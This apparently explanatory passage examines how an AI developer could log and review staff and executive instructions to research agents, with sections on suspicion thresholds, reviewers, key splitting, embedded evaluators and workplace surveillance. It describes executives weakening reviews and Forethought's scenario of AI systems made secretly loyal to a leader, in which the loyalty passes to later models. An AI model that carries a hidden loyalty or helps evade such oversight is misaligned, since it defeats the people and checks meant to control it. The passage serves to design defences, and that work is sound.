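*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose that holding a file back for a day does 1 unit of harm if the engineer is honest and prevents 99 units if the engineer is malicious. Holding it back is then worthwhile if the probability that the engineer is malicious is above 1%. If wrongly dismissing an honest engineer is nine times as bad as keeping a malicious one under close supervision, dismissal is worthwhile only if that probability is above 90%.

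In the earlier invented example, the engineer's four split requests raised the odds of malice to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. That is enough to justify holding the file back, asking a question and requiring a second person to approve the next change. Suppose that a malicious author would produce a file this skewed 80% of the time, while the reruns suggest that an honest author's request would do so 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 20, or about 44%. The developer might reasonably suspend the engineer's access to training data while it investigates, but the engineer is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the reruns instead show that an honest request would also produce the skew 80% of the time, the probability stays at about 5%.

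Courts also use different thresholds for different consequences. In most US civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that courts generally do not quantify.

The FBI's procedures show that flags may rarely lead to blame. Between June 2023 and November 2024, it decided more than 800 cases of improper searches and found negligence in six. Five of those employees had not applied the standard thoughtfully, and the sixth had used the wrong label to avoid writing a reason. By the time of the inspector general's review, the FBI had referred only one employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct.

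A first finding of negligence leads to suspended access and retraining, and a third within two years can lead to a referral. Even so, some employees waited months for a decision, and staff spoke of "FISA jail". A developer could also question staff whose instructions it had picked at random, so that being questioned did not imply suspicion.

### What the author knew

An engineer may be to blame without having set out to favour the chief executive. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that has influenced many US states, distinguishes several states of mind. Applied to the leadership file, they would look roughly like this:

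- Purpose: the engineer wants the file to favour the chief executive.
- Knowledge: the engineer is practically certain that the cut will have this effect, whether or not the engineer wants it.
- Recklessness: the agent warns that the cut may remove mostly one side's answers, and the engineer understands the risk but goes ahead without a good reason.
- Negligence: the engineer does not notice the risk, although a reasonably careful engineer would have.

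Wilful blindness covers people who avoid learning what they already suspect. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A reckless person is aware of a substantial risk but need not think it highly probable or do anything to avoid finding out.

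People who delegate to AI can easily remain ignorant by setting a goal and leaving the details to the machine, as many did in the die-roll experiments. An engineer who suspects that the cut will favour the chief executive could tell the agent not to list the answers it removes. The log would preserve that message, which might count as a deliberate step to stay ignorant, but an honest engineer might send it just to avoid a long list.

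A stated-purpose form can make it harder for an engineer to stay ignorant in this way. If the engineer must record how many answers from each point of view remain, they have to look at the balance or invent the numbers. Invented numbers would be a false statement, and investigators could check them against the file without having to know what the engineer was thinking when the agent made the cut.

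## Who reviews the logs, and who watches senior staff

Investigators can check the engineer's numbers because the engineer doesn't run the log, the form or the investigation. A chief executive may be able to influence all three. The chief executive could also bypass the engineer and ask an agent directly for the flattering examples. Review can stop this only if the log covers the executive's account, somebody is willing to read those entries, and that person can act on what they find.

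### An executive who controls the review

An executive could weaken the review without altering the logs. They could ask for an exemption on the grounds that their sessions contain merger plans or legal advice, and this may well be true. They could tell the security team to close a case. They could help choose the reviewing model and its prompt, and pick a version that treats requests from senior staff as routine.

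Banerjee and Aarne treat executives as a distinct threat for similar reasons. Senior leaders can override controls and present unusual access as a business need, and they may influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of the danger of concentrated power without accountability. Enron had a board and an outside auditor throughout, so a nominal reviewer is not enough.

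Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research group's report on how a few people could use AI to seize power, describes where this might lead. A chief executive who has replaced most staff with obedient AI systems orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. The scenario requires far more capable AI than existed when Forethought published it. But several of the proposed mitigations would also suit today's research agents:

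- The developer logs internal AI use and compares it with each user's official duties. A chief executive who edited post-training data would stand out, because that is rarely part of the job.
- Agents help with research that could serve good or bad ends, and people review it carefully afterwards. Alternatively, agents refuse until several people have signed off. Projects that use more computing power need more signatures.
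- Different human teams control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work.
- When a powerful capability stays restricted, several trusted parties receive the logs of its use. They could include the board, auditors and legislators from more than one political party.
- A red team tries to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions, which tests all the defences together.

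Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but argues that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful people may resist losing their own oversight. Measures that barely slow work down are also harder to abolish on grounds of productivity. These are arguments rather than evidence, but they favour logging executives' instructions early, before anyone has a particular reason to object.

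### Who could do the reviewing

A developer has at least six candidates. The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical company.

| Reviewer | Independence from executives | Technical context | Access to secrets | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Low | High for their own team | Already has it | Can stop the team's work |
| Security team | Low | Moderate | Broad | Can suspend accounts, unless an executive objects |
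| Board committee | Moderate to high | Usually low | Can demand it, often through executives | Can press for the chief executive's removal |
| Outside auditor | Moderate, since the company usually pays | Varies | Set by contract | Can report or resign |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate to high | High | Broad but negotiated | Can publish, within agreed limits |
| Government body | High | Often low | Can compel it where the law allows | Can fine, sue or prosecute |

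An engineer's manager is a natural choice to review the engineer's requests first, but a chief executive has no manager except the board. A security team probably knows the log best, but its head usually reports to an executive.

The board can dismiss a chief executive, but its committees mostly work from what management brings them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can reject advice from the internal safety group, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Such a committee would not learn about an executive's own instructions to AI agents unless somebody reported them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit is exercising less oversight than it agreed to with state attorneys general.

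Financial ties between evaluators and developers complicate outside review. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. However, it named the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will also pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

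A government body can act without the developer's consent, but often only after the harm has happened. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other alleged failures of control. Lawsuits usually let the state demand internal records. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so an agency that answers to a head of state should not be the only outside body reading the logs.

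No single reviewer is both well placed to notice the chief executive's request and able to stop it. A sensible division is for the security team and embedded evaluators to look for problems, and for a board committee to act on them. If the committee does nothing, the evaluators need the right to publish or to tell a regulator. The FBI's improper searches similarly came to light because lawyers and judges outside the Bureau examined them.

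### Limiting what one person can do

An executive's sessions may contain secrets that ordinary reviewers should not read, but the developer can still log the sessions. It can encrypt the entries and divide the key among several people, so that no one person can open the entries alone or stop the others from opening them.

Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 for splitting a key among several people so that none of them can recover it alone. In a simplified version, the key is the number 7, and the software hides it in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The chair of the board committee receives the point on the line at *x* = 1, which is 10. The outside auditor receives 13, the value at *x* = 2, and the head of security receives 16, the value at *x* = 3. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key at *x* = 0. One person has only a single point, and a line through one point can cross *x* =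 0 anywhere. Real systems apply the same idea with enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. The head of security therefore could not recover the key alone, whether under pressure from the chief executive or out of curiosity about them.

An outside copy of the encrypted entries, or at least of the log's top fingerprint, would expose a later deletion.

Some exemptions from recording may be necessary, for example during an outage. The developer can give each exemption an end date, report it to the board committee, and require several people to approve it. But if the approvers all report to the same executive, they could all give in to a threat from that executive. At least one approver should therefore have a job and a budget that the executive doesn't control.

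The reviewing model needs similar protection, however accurate it is. Forethought warns that AI systems used for an audit might have secret loyalties. A developer could have one group run the model while another keeps the approved prompt, the threshold for flagging entries and a fingerprint of the model's weights. An outside evaluator could run a second model on the same entries.

The board committee could also authorise a test in which a malicious instruction appears under the chief executive's account. If no flag reaches the committee, something is wrong with the coverage, the model or the people who handle its flags.

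### What outsiders could see by December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The companies have since agreed to rather different terms.

METR's arrangement gives broader access than the other. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

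METR's access reportedly excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Staff instructions are not on that list, so METR may be able to read them wherever Anthropic's risk teams can. Neither organisation appears to have said whether METR will. The exclusion for privileged material could also hide a request that an executive routed through a company lawyer.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR lacks the legal powers that bank inspectors have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get larger teams and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. If all six did nothing but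 read instructions, at five minutes per instruction, they would read 576 a day, or under 0.6% of the 100,000 at the invented developer.

They could achieve more by checking the review itself. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims.

For example, a developer could claim that it logged every instruction its executives gave last quarter. An evaluator could test this by comparing the log with the servers' request counts for each account.

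OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers. One of the team's four topics is internal deployment, so it may see some staff instructions along with the models' replies. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

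The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) would matter a great deal in a case about an executive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the chief executive's sessions were missing from the log, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

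The other three agreements are less relevant because they concern what models do, not what staff ask them to do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitors, and the company Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. These could support a review of the instructions executives give to AI agents, but the accord is voluntary, and reports about it mention no duty to keep or read a log of those instructions.

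Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has forbidden retaliation against employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer need not share it with that person. The law does not require developers to log instructions to AI agents. If a log existed, the law might protect a safety researcher who reported finding in it that an executive had tried to give a model a secret loyalty, but a modest bias in a model's answers about company leadership would probably not count as a catastrophic danger.

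### The log as a means of surveillance

A complete log would also record honest employees' doubts about the company. A researcher might ask an agent to check whether the company's published safety claims are true, summarise the law on whistleblowing, or help draft a complaint to a regulator. An executive who could search the log for "attorney general" might find an employee willing to report them. Better coverage and identity checks would make such employees easier to identify.

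Executives have misused security staff in this way before. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security team try to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised him and a senior hire. The team failed, and UK regulators later fined Staley about £642,000.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees with such fears are unlikely to ask a logged agent candid questions.

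Review may discourage safety research more than other work because safety research often requires alarming requests. For example, a researcher may have to create a secret loyalty in a test model to learn how to detect one. Researchers who expect an interview after every such request might choose a less alarming topic.

Monitoring can increase rule-breaking. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees for *Stripped of Agency*, in the *Journal of Management*, and found that monitored staff broke more workplace rules. The survey could not show that monitoring was the cause, since employers may monitor people they already distrust. But in an experiment with about 200 people, those told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers argue that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated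 them fairly.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) found that theft by waiters fell by about 22% when 392 US restaurants installed software that alerted managers to suspected theft. However, a 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar found only a weak correlation, about 0.09, between electronic monitoring and harmful behaviour at work. The restaurant software looked for a specific offence that left a clear trace in the sales records, whereas goal tampering may leave no such trace in an instruction. None of these studies concerned AI researchers or people planning a serious conspiracy.

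Staff may also hide useful work. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein describes workers at a Chinese phone factory who had found faster ways to do their jobs but followed the official method when managers were watching. Output rose by 10% to 15% on lines he screened from view with a curtain.

If researchers respond to a log by moving work to personal computers, the developer loses those records and also finds it harder to pick out malicious insiders among the honest staff who avoid the log. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of malicious insiders use an unlogged route, compared with 1% of honest staff. Finding that someone has used one then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If unpopular monitoring drives 25% of honest staff to do the same, the ratio falls to 2. Any large move away from logged agents would have a similar effect.

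### What privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows employers to monitor staff only if they have a specific purpose and a lawful basis, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary. Consent is usually a poor basis because employees can seldom refuse freely. Systematic monitoring generally also requires a written assessment of the risks to staff.

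In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he knew in advance that his employer might read the content of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A developer that logs instructions in Europe should therefore tell staff exactly what it records and who may read it. In Germany, a works council would normally have a say before the system starts.

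The EU's AI Act also classes some AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. A model that reviews logs and scores employees for suspicious behaviour could fall into that class, although the main duties for such systems had not taken effect by December 2026.

US employers have much more freedom. Federal wiretapping law has exceptions for consent and for some monitoring of an employer's own systems. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies the right to request the personal data their employer holds about them. Federal labour law limits surveillance of staff who organise over working conditions, but it generally doesn't protect managers and supervisors. For most instructions to agents, an American developer's own rules would probably protect staff more than the law does.

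### Keeping the log to its purpose

The surveillance objection is a good reason to restrict the log, but not to abandon it. Developers already record much of this text to monitor their agents, so the risk of surveillance exists even if nobody reviews the instructions for goal tampering. Staff could be better protected under a log with written limits than under an agent-monitoring log that any senior manager can search.

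The first limit is on why reviewers may search the logs. The developer could allow searches for tampering with models and serious security threats, and forbid searches for performance reviews, office disputes or finding out who spoke to a regulator. Broad terms such as "concerning behaviour" are risky here. Anthropic uses that phrase in its "eyes on everything" goal, which covers insiders in general but does not mention executives or specify who will read the records.

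Reviewers can also begin without knowing who wrote a request. They could see the request, the author's role and the agent's access, with a code in place of the author's name. Two people from different departments would have to agree before the system revealed the name. This gives less protection to people in small teams, where the role alone may identify the author.

How long to keep the logs is harder to settle. An investigator may need the engineer's messages a year after release, but a dissenter is safer if the company deletes theirs after a month. The developer could help the dissenter by deleting routine entries early, and could keep sensitive ones under a key divided among several people. Early deletion would still remove some revealing messages.

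Staff need a way to raise concerns without leaving a searchable record under their name. One option is a confidential channel to a person, such as a board member or an outside lawyer. Leaving this channel out of the logs barely weakens the review, because nobody can use it to instruct an agent.

Reviewers should have to follow the rules they enforce, so each search of the log needs its own entry with the searcher's name, the search terms and a reason written beforehand. If Barclays' security team had been searching such a log, an auditor would have seen an attempt to unmask a letter writer. Someone outside the review team has to read these entries, which is manageable because there are far fewer of them than instructions. If reviewers make 200 searches a week, an auditor who spends five minutes on each could read them all in about 17 hours.

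An outside auditor can check the company's searches while the company records what the auditor opens, and the board committee can see both sets of records, so there is no need for an endless series of reviewers. The arrangement fails if all three collude, but that would take many more people than misconduct by one executive with an obedient agent.

Executives should be subject to the same recording, retention and random sampling as everyone else, because the threat includes them. Equal treatment may also make the system easier for staff to accept, given Thiel and colleagues' finding about fairness. The developer could publish how many accounts are not logged and how many of those belong to senior staff. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such figures.

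It is also unclear what reviewers should do when the board supports the executive. Evaluators can publish their findings, but a developer may redact the evidence or end the contract. A regulator can step in only if somebody reports the conduct and it breaks a law. A chief executive who has the board's approval and openly instructs an agent to favour the company's leadership may not have broken any law.
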